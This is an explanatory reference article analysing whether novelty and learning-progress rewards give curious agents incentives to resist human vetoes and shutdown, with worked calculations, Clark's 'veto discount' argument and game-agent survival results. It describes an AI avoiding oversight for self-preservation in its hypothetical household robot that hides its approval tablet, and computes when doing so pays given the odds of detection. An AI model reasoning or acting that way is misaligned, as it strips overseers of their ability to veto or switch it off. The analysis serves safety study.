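# Whether novelty and learning-progress rewards create instrumental pressure against oversight

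## What are novelty and learning-progress rewards, and where can a human veto enter?

Novelty and learning-progress rewards are numbers that a learning machine computes from its own experience and is trained to increase. A novelty reward is high in situations that the machine has rarely met or predicts badly. A learning-progress reward is high for activities at which the machine is improving. Researchers use both to train robots and software agents when nobody has written a score for good behaviour, or when the score arrives too rarely to learn from. Some of these agents also choose their own goals, and sooner or later they will choose one that a person wants to forbid. Whether the reward then gives the agent a reason to make such prohibitions rarer or weaker depends on what the reward measures and which part of the agent receives it.

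### The two-part agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step $t$ it observes the state $s_t$ of its environment, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

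$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward ten steps away keeps about 90 per cent of its value, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ it keeps about 35 per cent. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts.

Engineers usually write a reward to fit a task, so an agent playing a video game might be rewarded for its score. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) defines intrinsic reward as reward computed only from what the agent observes during its lifetime. Designers can add it to a task reward with a small weight or use it alone.

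An autotelic agent (from the Greek for "self" and "end") generates, selects and practises its own goals. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes a loop that most such agents share. The agent observes its surroundings, a goal selector picks a goal, and a goal-conditioned policy, which takes both the state and the goal as inputs, acts until the attempt ends. The agent then stores what happened, works out how well it did, and updates the goal selector and the policy. Each goal pairs a description with a function that measures whether the agent has achieved it, so no outside judge has to score the attempt.

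The policy learns from a reward for reaching its current goal, while the selector learns from novelty or learning progress. A veto overrules the selector's choice of goal. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes this structure as two nested decision problems, in which an upper policy chooses a goal $g$ and a lower policy receives a reward of 1 for arriving at $g$ and 0 everywhere else. Fixing the goal lets the lower policy search a much smaller space, but according to Gershman, the agent may persevere with a bad goal.

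Many agents rewarded for novelty or prediction error represent no goals and drift towards whatever brings reward. A person can block their actions or switch them off, but cannot veto their goals because they don't choose any. Colas and colleagues list several agents that do use novelty to choose goals, favouring those from rarely visited regions of the goal space. A person can veto these goals just as they can veto a learning-progress agent's.

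### Counting visits and measuring surprise

The simplest novelty reward is a count bonus,

$$r(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}},$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of times the agent has visited state $s$. The first visit pays 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. For an agent that sees through a camera, hardly any two images are identical, so nearly every count would stay at one. Researchers therefore use smoothed counts, which treat similar images as repeat visits. Either way the bonus wears out. An agent that stays in one kitchen gradually exhausts what the kitchen can pay.

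Prediction error measures novelty differently. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, gave their agents a forward model, a neural network that predicts the next observation from the current one and the action. If $x_t$ is the observation and $\phi$ a network that boils an image down to a short list of features, the reward is

$$r_t = -\log p\big(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t\big).$$

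This quantity is the surprisal. The reward is about 0.01 for an outcome the model gave a probability of 0.99, and about 4.6 for one it gave a probability of 0.01. Burda and colleagues used the squared distance between the predicted and actual features, which corresponds to surprisal when the model's errors follow a bell curve of fixed width. Their agents made progress in many video games using only this reward, without access to the score.

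### The noisy television

Prediction error has a well-known defect as a reward. Suppose the environment contains a television that jumps to one of ten channels at random whenever the agent presses the remote. Even a perfect model can only give each channel a probability of one in ten, so every press yields a reward of $\log 10$, or about 2.3, indefinitely. The reward from the rest of the environment falls towards zero as the model learns it, so an agent that maximises prediction error ends up in front of the television.

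Burda and colleagues built the television to test whether this happens. They used a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the last room and no reward before that. Agents without curiosity never found the goal in any trial, while agents with a prediction-error bonus typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed its channel, learning slowed drastically, though some agents still came to reach the goal consistently after long training.

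The underlying problem is that prediction error combines epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's own ignorance and shrinks with more data, with aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the world and does not shrink. A count bonus on raw images has much the same problem, since each burst of static is a picture that the agent has never seen. Belikov suggests an easy workaround, which is to compute the reward on features that a network has learned by predicting which action the agent took, so that the features capture only what the agent controls. But when Burda and colleagues tried features of this type in the maze, the television slowed those agents too, presumably because they controlled the remote. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, still call robust exploration in the presence of such noise an open problem.

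### Learning progress

The remedy that matters most here is to reward the fall in error instead of the error. Let $e_k$ be the model's error on some event before an update and $e_{k+1}$ its error afterwards. The reward is then

$$r = e_k - e_{k+1}.$$

The agent's prediction error on static is as large after an update as before it, so static yields no reward on average. A door that the agent is just learning to open yields a high reward for a while, then none. Learning-progress rewards therefore steer the agent away from what it already knows and from what it cannot learn.

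Hou and colleagues turn this into a working algorithm. One network predicts the next observation, and a second predicts how large the first one's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is this predicted old error minus the actual new error, both on a logarithmic scale. They use a second network instead of rerunning a saved copy of the old model because a single old model may do well on one event by luck, which can make the reward negative even though the agent has learned something. The second network's prediction averages out such luck. They prove, under assumptions that include independent, bell-shaped noise, that the averaged reward is zero exactly when the new data have taught the model nothing. They concede that the theorems are hard to extend to other kinds of noise. For noisier settings they rely on experiments with digit images, a 3D maze and Atari games, and report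 faster convergence and better exploration than rival methods.

Autotelic agents mostly apply the same idea to goals. Write $C_t(g)$ for the agent's competence at goal $g$ at time $t$, the probability that it succeeds when it tries. Learning progress over $k$ further rounds of practice is

$$LP(g) = C_{t+k}(g) - C_t(g).$$

A rise in competence from 0.2 to 0.5 counts as 0.3 of learning progress, and a rise from 0.95 to 0.96 counts as 0.01. Designers can't observe future competence, so they estimate the next change from the change over the most recent stretch of practice. Many also take the absolute value of the change, so that the agent returns to skills that are getting worse.

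This makes learning progress much less vulnerable to noise, but how much less depends on how well progress is estimated. If a goal succeeds half the time by pure luck, the success rates of two batches of ten attempts will differ by about 0.18 on average, and a selector that uses the absolute difference will count this as progress. With a thousand attempts in each batch, the average difference falls to about 0.02. To the extent that progress is badly measured, a learning-progress reward acts as a novelty reward.

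Burda and colleagues trace both rewards to papers that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991, one on rewarding a model's prediction error and one on rewarding its improvement. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan brought the improvement reward into robotics in the 2000s. Gershman credits 2007 work by Oudeyer and others with recognizing that improvement makes a better reward than the current level of performance, which leaves agents stuck in unpredictable places. Until then, learning progress had meant progress in prediction. According to Colas and colleagues, Oudeyer and Kaplan also proposed rewarding progress in competence in 2007, and goal selectors now use this form.

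A recent example is MAGELLAN, which Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, built around a small language model of 248 million parameters. The agent lives in a text world where it can pick up objects, grow plants and raise animals. In the main experiment it had 25,000 goals to choose from, 80 per cent of them impossible. A second trained copy of the language model estimates the agent's competence at every goal, including goals it has never tried, by generalising from similar ones. The selector then draws goals in proportion to

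$$\big|C_t(g) - C_{t-N}(g)\big|,$$

the absolute change in estimated competence over the last $N$ updates of the estimator. It also makes some draws at random, and that share falls from all of them at the start to a fifth. Over 500,000 practice episodes MAGELLAN was the only method to reach 90 per cent success in every category of goal without an expert sorting the goals into groups beforehand. Gaven and colleagues themselves advise against generalising from a small model in a controlled text world to open-ended learning in the real one.

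### Where a human can intervene

Some robots also choose their own practice. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2024) describes a robot that uses its free time to rehearse the skill whose predicted improvement would most help with the tasks people give it. In *Deliberate Practice* (2026), a two-armed robot works with bread, oatmeal and a set of drawers, where toast is worth 1 and microwaved oatmeal 2. One of the comparison methods uses pure learning progress, practising whichever skill has the largest expected gain in competence. This method favours skills that are easy to learn and often wastes time on skills irrelevant to the task. An owner who finds the robot opening and closing the same drawer all afternoon may veto the practice because it is wasteful, even without fearing the robot.

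Suppose a household robot selects practice tasks by absolute learning progress and shows each one to its owner on a tablet before starting. The tablet and the owner together are the approval process. The robot proposes to practise pouring from a hot kettle because its competence at pouring has risen from 0.2 to 0.4 in a week. The owner can intervene at three points. These points are this reference's addition to the loop described by Colas and colleagues, which includes no overseer.

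A human can first intervene after the selector chooses a goal and before the robot moves. The owner taps "no", and the robot has to choose another goal. From here on, "veto" means a human decision that forbids a goal. The policy has not acted, so there is no behaviour to correct. The robot loses the progress it would have made with the kettle, minus whatever progress it makes on the substitute.

The second point where a veto can enter is during practice. Suppose the owner has allowed pouring, but the robot swings the kettle too close to a child, and a safety controller replaces the swing with a stop. This intervention, called action modification, leaves the goal in place, and the robot may still reach it by a slower route. It affects the policy, which must now learn while some of its commands produce different movements from the ones it specified.

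At the third point the owner switches the robot off, which stops the current goal and every later one. The loss of reward can be very large if the designers count the end of a run as the end of all reward, but it may be close to zero if the robot resumes the next day as though nothing had happened. Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode signal from their games, so dying only returned the agent to the starting area, which earned little reward because it was familiar. The agents still learned to avoid dying.

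The effect of a veto also depends on how the robot's software records it. If the software records a vetoed goal as a failed attempt, the estimated competence at pouring falls, say from 0.4 towards 0. Absolute learning progress counts a fall the same as a rise, so the selector proposes the kettle more often until the estimate settles, which would look like stubbornness to the robot's owner. If the software instead discards the vetoed choice and draws again, the estimate stays roughly where it was, the measured progress goes to zero, and the kettle comes up only among the random draws. Gaven and colleagues had no human approving goals and tested neither case, but both results follow from their formula.

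If the robot's observations include the tablet, and the owner's answers follow no pattern the robot can learn, the tablet is a noisy television. A prediction-error reward could then draw the robot towards asking and being refused.

### Pressure and resistance

Instrumental pressure is different from resistance. An agent is under instrumental pressure when its expected return would be higher if vetoes were rarer or weaker. This is a fact about the reward and the situation, and one can establish it by calculation. Resistance is behaviour that actually makes vetoes rarer or weaker. Pressure can exist without resistance. For example, a chess program would score better if its opponents fell asleep, but it can only move pieces, so it can't make them do so. Dropping a forbidden goal also leads to fewer vetoes, but it does not count as resistance here because the approval process is meant to have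 that effect.

What has to be true for a reward to turn pressure into resistance? The following four conditions are this reference's own working test.

1. The veto lowers the agent's return.
2. Some action available to the agent makes vetoes less likely.
3. The learning rule credits that action with the later gain.
4. The gain exceeds what the action costs.

The first condition alone gives a reason to want fewer vetoes, and the other three decide whether anything follows from it. They fit into one inequality. Let $c$ be the return that the agent loses per veto, $\Delta p$ the drop in the probability of a veto that some action brings about, $k$ the cost of that action, and $H$ the number of later proposals over which the learning rule gives the action credit. The action pays if

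$$\sum_{i=1}^{H} \gamma^i \, \Delta p \, c > k.$$

Suppose the robot can slide the tablet behind the bread bin, where the owner often forgets to look. Each veto reduces the robot's reward by 0.1, and hiding the tablet lowers the chance of a veto by 0.3 but loses 0.2 in reward from missed practice. Without discounting, hiding the tablet saves an average of 0.03 per proposal, so the total saving exceeds the loss at the seventh proposal. If the learning rule credits a choice only with its immediate result, then $H = 0$, the left side is zero, and hiding the tablet never produces a net gain, however much reward a veto removes.

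The test concerns resistance that the reward produces. A robot that practises at night because the kitchen is free will also meet fewer vetoes, since its owner is asleep, but this does not count because gains from avoiding vetoes did not shape the habit. Meeting the conditions does not guarantee resistance, because the agent still has to discover how to avoid vetoes, by accident or by planning with a model of the household.

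The third condition is harder to meet than it appears in a two-part agent. The policy can move the tablet, but its reward depends only on the current goal, and hiding the tablet doesn't help it pour from a kettle. The selector is worse off under the veto, but it can only pick goals. For the reward to produce resistance, the selector would have to pick a goal such as "put the tablet behind the bread bin" and value it for the approvals that follow. Gershman's upper decision problem allows this in principle, because choosing one goal changes the state from which the agent chooses the next, although the reward he proposes adds up surprises only within the pursuit of a single goal. In MAGELLAN, Gaven and colleagues define the best selector as the one that leaves the agent with the highest average competence at the end of training. A selector that truly optimised this target would take the tablet's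 later effects into account, but the one they built scores each goal by its own recent progress.

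## How much reward does a veto cost a curious agent?

The first of the four conditions for resistance is that a veto lowers the agent's return. Novelty and learning progress both have simple formulas, so the loss can be calculated by hand. The calculations below are illustrations made for this reference. They assume a goal selector that knows how quickly it will learn each goal and maximises its total reward over the rest of its training. Real selectors are cruder, so the results show how much reward this idealised agent would lose, but do not predict how any existing robot would respond.

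### Progress adds up to the competence gained

Suppose the selector's reward at each step is the rise in competence at the goal it is practising. Over $T$ steps of practice on goal $g$, the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[C_{t+1}(g) - C_t(g)\big] = C_T(g) - C_0(g).$$

This is a telescoping sum, in which every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. A robot whose competence goes from 0.2 to 0.5, slips to 0.4 and then climbs to 0.9 receives 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5. The total is 0.7, the same as if it had gone straight from 0.2 to 0.9. Because competence cannot exceed 1, a goal can never yield more than $1 - C_0(g)$ in total. Forbidding a goal at which the robot already succeeds 95 per cent of the time therefore reduces its total reward by at most 0.05, and forbidding a goal it could never learn doesn't reduce it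 at all.

*Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) relies on the same cancellation. Its subject is a teacher program that earns a reward for getting a student program past a performance threshold quickly. Adding the student's learning progress to that reward tells the teacher more about the effect of its choices, and does not change which teaching policy is best. This follows from a general result about reward shaping, the practice of adding hints to a reward that comes too rarely. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets it out, a bonus of the form

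$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ is any score for states and $s'$ is the state that follows $s$, changes the total reward only by a constant. Learning progress has this form when $\gamma = 1$ and $\Phi$ is competence. In the teacher's case the constant does no harm, presumably because every successful run ends near the same threshold. An autotelic agent has no such finishing line and often no other reward. The competence it ends with is then all it has to gain, and a veto that lowers this competence lowers its return by the same amount.

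### Ten goals and a limited practice budget

The competence an agent loses to a veto depends on how much time it has left. Suppose a household robot has ten goals, all at competence 0, and each takes 100 steps of practice to reach competence 1 at a steady rate. With 500 steps left, the robot can master five goals. If its owner vetoes two of the ten, it can still master five of the remaining eight, so the vetoes don't reduce its return. With 1,000 steps left, it could have mastered all ten, but the vetoes limit it to eight and reduce its return by 20 per cent.

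In general, if there are $n$ goals that take $m$ steps each, the owner blocks $b$ of them and the robot has $B$ steps left, the loss in mastered goals is

$$\max\!\big(0,\ \min(n,\, B/m) - (n-b)\big).$$

In the example the loss begins at 800 steps. Below that, the robot runs out of time before it runs out of goals.

Some goals can be learned only after others. Suppose the robot cannot learn to pour, stir or stack until it can grip, and the owner forbids it to practise gripping. This single veto blocks four goals, and with 1,000 steps left it reduces the robot's reward by 40 per cent. With 500 steps left, it still doesn't reduce the reward, because six goals remain. It also has no effect on the reward if the robot has already mastered gripping and may keep using the skill.

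Robots do seem to learn in this kind of order. In *CURIOUS*, Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated robot arm on four groups of goals, or modules. The arm first learned to move its gripper to a target, then to push a cube, then to pick it up and place it, and finally to stack it on another. In the run they plot, the arm made little progress on the last two modules during the first 35,000 attempts. They did not test whether blocking an early module would have delayed the later ones, so we can only guess how much of the 40 per cent carries over to a real system.

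The example also makes all goals equally easy, which hides a possible loss. Suppose one goal takes 50 steps and the other nine take 100 each. A robot with 500 steps can master the quick goal and spend the rest on others, gaining 5.5 goals' worth of competence. A veto on the quick goal leaves it with 5, a loss of 9 per cent. So a robot that is short of time loses the difference between what it would gain from the forbidden goal and from the best substitute in the same time. If it does not yet know which goals are quick, it also loses option value, the value of keeping a choice open, which this calculation leaves out.

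Shutdown is a different kind of loss because it removes time. If the owner switches the robot off for good after 200 steps, it will have mastered two goals. The robot that had 500 steps would lose 60 per cent of its return this way, though it would lose nothing from the two vetoes. The robot that had 1,000 steps would lose 80 per cent.

In a system built like CURIOUS, vetoing a goal might not stop the agent from learning it, because the agent stores its experience and replays it as though it had been pursuing some other goal. A robot that may not practise stacking could still get better at it from recordings in which one cube happened to land on another. About a tenth of the agent's attempts are self-tests on randomly chosen modules, and an approval process that covered only choices driven by learning progress would miss them. Colas and colleagues had no approval process, so these conclusions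 about vetoes are this reference's own.

### What discounting does to the loss

In the 1,000-step example, the owner's veto of two goals doesn't change the robot's rewards for the first 800 steps. The whole loss comes in the last 200 steps, when the robot has nothing left to learn. Discounting therefore shrinks this loss much more than it shrinks the loss from an early shutdown. The table shows the share of its discounted return that the robot loses, calculated from the first step.

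| Intervention, with 1,000 steps left | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 0.999$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto on two independent goals | 20% | 13% | 0.03% |
| Veto on one goal that three others need | 40% | 29% | 0.24% |
| Shutdown after 200 steps | 80% | 71% | 13% |

A moderate discount factor of 0.99 per step nearly eliminates the reward lost to the two vetoes. But this result depends on what counts as a step. If the selector makes one decision per practice session and discounts per session, the same 1,000 steps may amount to only ten decisions, and the loss stays close to the undiscounted figure.

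A robot that discounts future rewards loses a larger share of its return to delay. Suppose the robot has to wait ten steps for its owner's answer before it can start, and the clock runs while it waits. Every reward then arrives ten steps later. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the delay reduces the return by nearly 10 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a robot that does not discount. A short-sighted robot would gain more from quicker answers than from fewer refusals.

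Strictly speaking, discounting also spoils the cancellation, because the plus and minus terms for the same moment now carry different weights. Gershman avoids this by building the discount factor into the reward. His agent is rewarded with reward prediction errors,

$$\delta_t = R_g(s_t) + \gamma \hat V_g(s_{t+1}) - \hat V_g(s_t),$$

where $R_g$ is the reward for reaching goal $g$ and $\hat V_g$ is the agent's estimate of the return it will get from pursuing $g$. The discounted sum of these errors telescopes to $V_g(s) - \hat V_g(s)$, the true value minus the estimate. For this to hold, the estimate must stay bounded and must change slowly or not at all while the errors accumulate.

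If pouring from the kettle has a true value of 0.7 and the robot's estimate is 0.4, the robot can earn a reward of 0.3 from that goal. If it can earn 0.25 from the next-best goal, a veto on the kettle reduces its reward by 0.05. When the robot has estimated a goal's value correctly, it earns no reward from that goal, however valuable the goal is, so the owner can forbid it without reducing the robot's reward.

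### Absolute progress rewards forgetting

The total reward a goal can yield has a ceiling only if a fall in competence counts as negative. CURIOUS and MAGELLAN both count it as positive. If a skill falls from 0.8 to 0.3 and then climbs back to 0.8, signed progress adds up to 0 but absolute progress adds up to 1.0, and the agent could repeat the cycle indefinitely.

Rewards of this kind have gone wrong before. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) cites a bicycle-riding robot that Randløv and Alstrøm described in 1998. The robot was rewarded for moving towards a goal, and it learned to ride in small circles, gaining reward on each approach without ever reaching the goal. An equal penalty for moving away would have cancelled the gain. Rewarding absolute progress is worse, because it rewards moving away as well as approaching.

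Colas and colleagues use absolute progress because a network that trains on new skills often loses old ones. They tested whether this helps by shifting the robot's perception of one cube partway through training, which ruined its ability to push that cube. Agents that chose modules by learning progress recovered 95 per cent of their earlier performance within 43,000 attempts, while agents that chose at random needed 78,000.

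This means a veto on a mastered skill now reduces the robot's reward, because the robot could have earned more by losing and regaining the skill. But a robot that can always refresh a half-forgotten skill never runs out of things to practise, so the two vetoes that reduced its reward by 20 per cent under signed progress may now not reduce it at all. The robot also loses more reward if it is shut down, because it could otherwise have kept earning reward without limit.

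No part of CURIOUS learns to exploit the cycle of forgetting and relearning. The agent uses absolute learning progress to set the odds of randomly choosing each kind of goal and to select which experience to replay, while its policy receives a reward of 0 when it reaches its goal and −1 when it does not. Deliberate forgetting would require a selector that can plan ahead and let a skill decay.

### What forbidden states cost under a novelty reward

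With the count bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$, the first $n$ visits to a single state bring in

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\sqrt{i}} \approx 2\sqrt{n}.$$

Because each further visit earns less than the one before, an agent does best by spreading its visits evenly. If it can reach any of $S$ states at will and has $T$ steps, it visits each state $T/S$ times and earns

$$S \times 2\sqrt{T/S} = 2\sqrt{TS}.$$

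Forbidding 19 of 100 states multiplies this total by $\sqrt{0.81}$, or 0.9, so the agent loses about 10 per cent. With 10,000 steps, the exact sums are about 1,859 without the veto and 1,685 with it, a loss of 9 per cent. The loss is roughly half the share of states forbidden because the agent spends the freed steps in permitted states, where each step earns somewhat less reward. An agent with only 50 steps loses nothing, since it has too few steps to visit all 81 permitted states.

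The reward lost to a veto also depends on when the veto comes. Suppose the agent has already visited each of the 100 states 100 times and has 1,000 steps to go. Forbidding 19 states now reduces the remaining reward by only about half a per cent, because every state offers about 0.1 per visit by then and the agent can visit the others instead. Under a learning-progress reward, a late veto can still cause a large loss if it forbids the one goal that the agent has not yet learned.

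These sums treat all states as equally easy to reach. If a single forbidden doorway cuts the agent off from half of its states, as a veto on gripping blocked the goals that depended on it, the loss is 29 per cent. The sums also assume that the bonus for a state only falls. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023) points out that rewards based on prediction error can break this assumption. The predicting network may forget what it learned earlier, as can happen in video games with several stages. Old states then earn a high reward again, as mastered skills do under absolute progress once they are forgotten.

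The pressure to avoid a veto can persist even as the curiosity bonus fades. Burda and colleagues divided their curiosity reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the agent's returns, which keeps the rewards at a steady size as the raw bonuses shrink. In a system trained this way, a 10 per cent loss of reward matters about as much late in training as early on, so percentages are a better guide here than raw amounts.

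In a world that keeps producing new states, an agent that can reach one at every step earns 1 per step and $T$ in total, instead of an amount that grows only with the square root of $T$. The agent then loses nothing if a veto covers a particular list of states, because it can always reach another new one, but it loses a great deal if the veto blocks the source of new states. For example, a robot confined to a kitchen with 100 states earns about 1,860 over 10,000 steps. If it could have earned 10,000 outside, a rule against going through the door reduces its reward by 81 per cent.

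Learning progress behaves the same way when new learnable goals keep arriving. The robot never has time for all of them, so it loses little reward when one is forbidden, unless that goal led to further goals. Belikov argues that an agent can exhaust or exploit a fixed intrinsic objective, and that open-ended learning needs a growing supply of challenges, for example from competing agents or a program that keeps generating environments. Designers who follow this advice reduce the reward an agent loses from most single vetoes and increase the reward it loses from shutdown. They also create a few goals that the agent would lose a lot of reward by giving up.

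### Clark's veto discount

So far, the share of return an agent loses to a veto has ranged from none to most of it. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues generally that a large class of agents always loses some. The paper is a single-author preprint from August 2026. Clark revised it through 45 rounds of criticism by panels of language models and acknowledges that this is not peer review.

The argument is short. Let $X^*$ be the degree to which an agent can expect to attain its goal if nobody ever intervenes, $v$ the probability that humans do intervene, and $L$ the expected loss when they do. The agent can then expect to attain

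$$X^* - d, \qquad d = vL.$$

Clark calls $d$ a discount, but it is unrelated to $\gamma$. Whenever $L$ is positive, $d$ rises with $v$, so the agent would do better if humans were less inclined to intervene. This holds whatever the agent's goal is. Clark concedes that the claim is nearly true by definition once its conditions are met, so the conditions are the most interesting part.

The most important condition is that the agent treats its goal as settled, so it expects an intervention to tell it nothing useful about its goal or competence and to prevent no mistake it would otherwise make. If the agent does expect useful corrections, $d$ can be negative, and it gains from being overruled. The goal must also take time and require the agent to keep running with the same goal throughout. The agent must maximise expected attainment, at least approximately, and be able to model the humans who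 might intervene. Clark excludes agents that stop at "good enough" and myopic agents whose planning horizon is shorter than the time the goal needs. The comparison also holds fixed how severe interventions are and what resources humans supply. Finally, the goal must not be defined so that attaining it requires humans to exist and do well. Learning progress generally meets this condition, since a robot could keep getting better at using drawers and kettles in an empty house, although it would need people to get better at conversation.

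Clark does not discuss curiosity rewards; this reference extends the argument to vetoes on practice goals. The size of $L$ depends on whose goal is considered. The policy's goal is to pour from the kettle, so a veto ends the attempt and $L$ is everything that remained to be attained. The selector's goal is to learn as much as possible, and it can still do so by other means, so $L$ is only the difference between the kettle and its substitute. Since the veto overrules the selector's choice, the smaller loss is the relevant one for a curious agent. Some vetoes may even help the selector. The learning-progress formula contains no term for whether the owner was right, but an owner who forbids practice on a drawer that is glued shut saves the robot time, and a selector that plans ahead would count that as a gain.

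The practice budget also shows that $d$ can vary widely in size without changing sign. Suppose the owner forbids each of the ten equal goals with a probability of 0.2, independently of the others. With 1,000 steps left, the robot expects to lose two goals out of ten, so $d$ is 20 per cent of its return. With 500 steps left, it loses something only if the owner forbids more than five goals, and $d$ is about 0.15 per cent. Clark's claim holds in both cases, but few actions would be worth taking to recover 0.15 per cent. Clark accepts that the argument establishes the direction of the incentive but not its magnitude. The paper cites Turner and colleagues' theorems on POWER, their measure of the value attainable from a state, only as evidence that such incentives are common.

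Clark calls a positive discount an incentive if some action that reduces vetoes is worth taking, and a regret if no such action is. This is close to the distinction between the first of the four conditions and the rest. A similar distinction appeared when Clark gave eight language models the premises in neutral wording and asked what followed. In a pilot, all eight concluded that possible intervention lowers expected attainment, but three declined to conclude that the agent has a reason to make intervention less likely. The instructions had described the override as outside the agent's control, and the three took this to mean that no action could affect it. After Clark reworded that premise, six of the eight models reached the full conclusion in most of their attempts. A single language model scored the test, and the results show only that models can follow the argument, not that they act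 on it.

To decide whether an action is worth its price, Clark compares it with simply accepting the veto. The net gain from action $i$ is

$$R_i = q_i \Delta_i - c_i - p_i\,(d_i' - d),$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that the action works, $\Delta_i$ the part of the discount it recovers, $c_i$ its cost, $p_i$ the probability that it provokes an intervention, and $d_i'$ the loss if it does. The last term covers something that the inequality for hiding the tablet left out, namely that the owner may notice and respond.

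Suppose the robot has 1,000 steps left, so that $d = 0.2$ of its return. Hiding the tablet would reduce the return by 0.02 and, with probability 0.6, halve the discount. But with probability 0.2, the owner would find the tablet and switch the robot off after 200 steps, for a loss of 0.8. The expected gain of 0.06 is smaller than the 0.02 lost by hiding the tablet plus the expected penalty of 0.12, so the robot is better off leaving the tablet where it is. If the owner never noticed, hiding the tablet would bring a net gain of 0.04. With only 500 steps left, the whole discount is smaller than the loss from hiding the tablet, so the robot would be worse off hiding it even if the owner never found out.

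## Have curiosity-driven agents learned to avoid being stopped?

Calculations can show that stopping a curious agent would reduce its reward, but finding out whether agents learn to prevent being stopped requires experiments. The most direct evidence comes from video games in 2017 and 2018. The agents did not choose goals, so nobody could have vetoed one, but their characters could die, and several agents learned to keep them alive.

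### Mario without a score

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues trained an agent to play *Super Mario Bros.* with prediction error as its only reward. The agent learned to cross more than 30 per cent of the first level. It also learned to dodge and kill enemies, although it received no reward for doing so or for staying alive. Pathak and colleagues suggest this may be because a character that dies early sees only a small part of the game, which the agent soon learns to predict, so the agent has to survive to find anything new.

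A pit 38 per cent of the way through the level stopped further progress. Jumping it takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. An agent that gets the sequence wrong falls in and dies, so it gets no reward from the far side that could teach it to jump. Similarly, a robot that never happened to move its owner's tablet could not learn that doing so leads to fewer vetoes.

The agent could also lose what it had learned. When it was moved to the third level without further training, it covered an average distance of about 319 units. After 1.5 million more training iterations on that level, again with curiosity as the only reward, it covered about 98. It couldn't get past a certain point and everything before that point was familiar, so it received almost no reward and its policy gradually degraded. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom.

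### What the agent counts after death

It is hard to tell from the Mario result whether the agent survived because of curiosity or because of how the software counted its rewards. Game software usually signals when an episode ends, and the learning algorithm counts no reward after that. Prediction error is never negative, so living longer can only add to the total. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small test environments for learning algorithms, includes one that isolates this effect. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state and end the episode early. It does best to stay in the first two states when the reward for each step is +1, and to leave when it is −1.

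In the large-scale study described earlier, Burda and colleagues point out that a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough to get a high score in *Breakout*, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. They add that previous experiments without outside rewards had neglected this. Pathak co-wrote the study, so the criticism probably applies to his Mario agent too.

This is why they removed the end-of-episode signal. Let $V(s)$ be the intrinsic return that the agent expects from state $s$ onwards, $s'$ the state it would have reached by surviving, and $s_0$ the start of the game. In this reference's notation, and leaving out one step of discounting, death costs the agent

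$$L_{\text{with signal}} = V(s'), \qquad L_{\text{without signal}} = V(s') - V(s_0).$$

If carrying on is worth 5 and starting again is worth 4, an agent that dies loses 5 with the end-of-episode signal and 1 without it. Burda and colleagues call death without the signal "just another transition", which the agent should avoid only if it is boring.

In practice, dying usually offered the agent little novelty, since it only returned the agent to the start. In *Breakout*, each brick knocked out makes the pattern of bricks more complicated, while losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall. The agent therefore kept the ball in play and collected points as a by-product.

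### Scores and survival

Burda and colleagues ran such agents in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a two-player version of *Pong*, two robot simulations and two mazes. They compared the Atari scores with those of an agent that pressed buttons at random. The curious agents scored higher in 75 per cent of the games when they predicted features learned by guessing their own actions, and in 70 per cent when they predicted the output of a fixed random network. In other games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agents did no better than random play or did worse, and some seemed to minimise the score.

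These scores are only indirect evidence about survival. In *Pong*, episodes grew longer while the score levelled off, because the agent was prolonging rallies instead of winning points. When curious agents controlled both paddles, rallies eventually became so long that the game software malfunctioned. This supports the idea that curiosity can keep a game going, but the rallies themselves may also be rewarding.

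*Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) includes a comparison agent that receives a small constant reward at every step and still gets the end-of-episode signal, so it can learn only to stay alive. This survival agent beat random play in 26 of 47 Atari games, while the two types of curious agent did so in 34 and 36. Its median score was 0.7 per cent of the human level, against about 8 and 7 per cent for the curious agents. Staying alive therefore probably explains some of the curious agents' success but not all of it. However, the survival agent reached human level in more games than either curious agent, and the comparison is rough because the agents used different learning algorithms.

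### Endings that lead somewhere new

Removing the signal also makes an agent more willing to risk death. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with 24 rooms per level and many ways to die. The agent's novelty reward is one network's error in predicting the output of another, whose weights are random and fixed. The error is high for unfamiliar images and falls as the first network trains on them.

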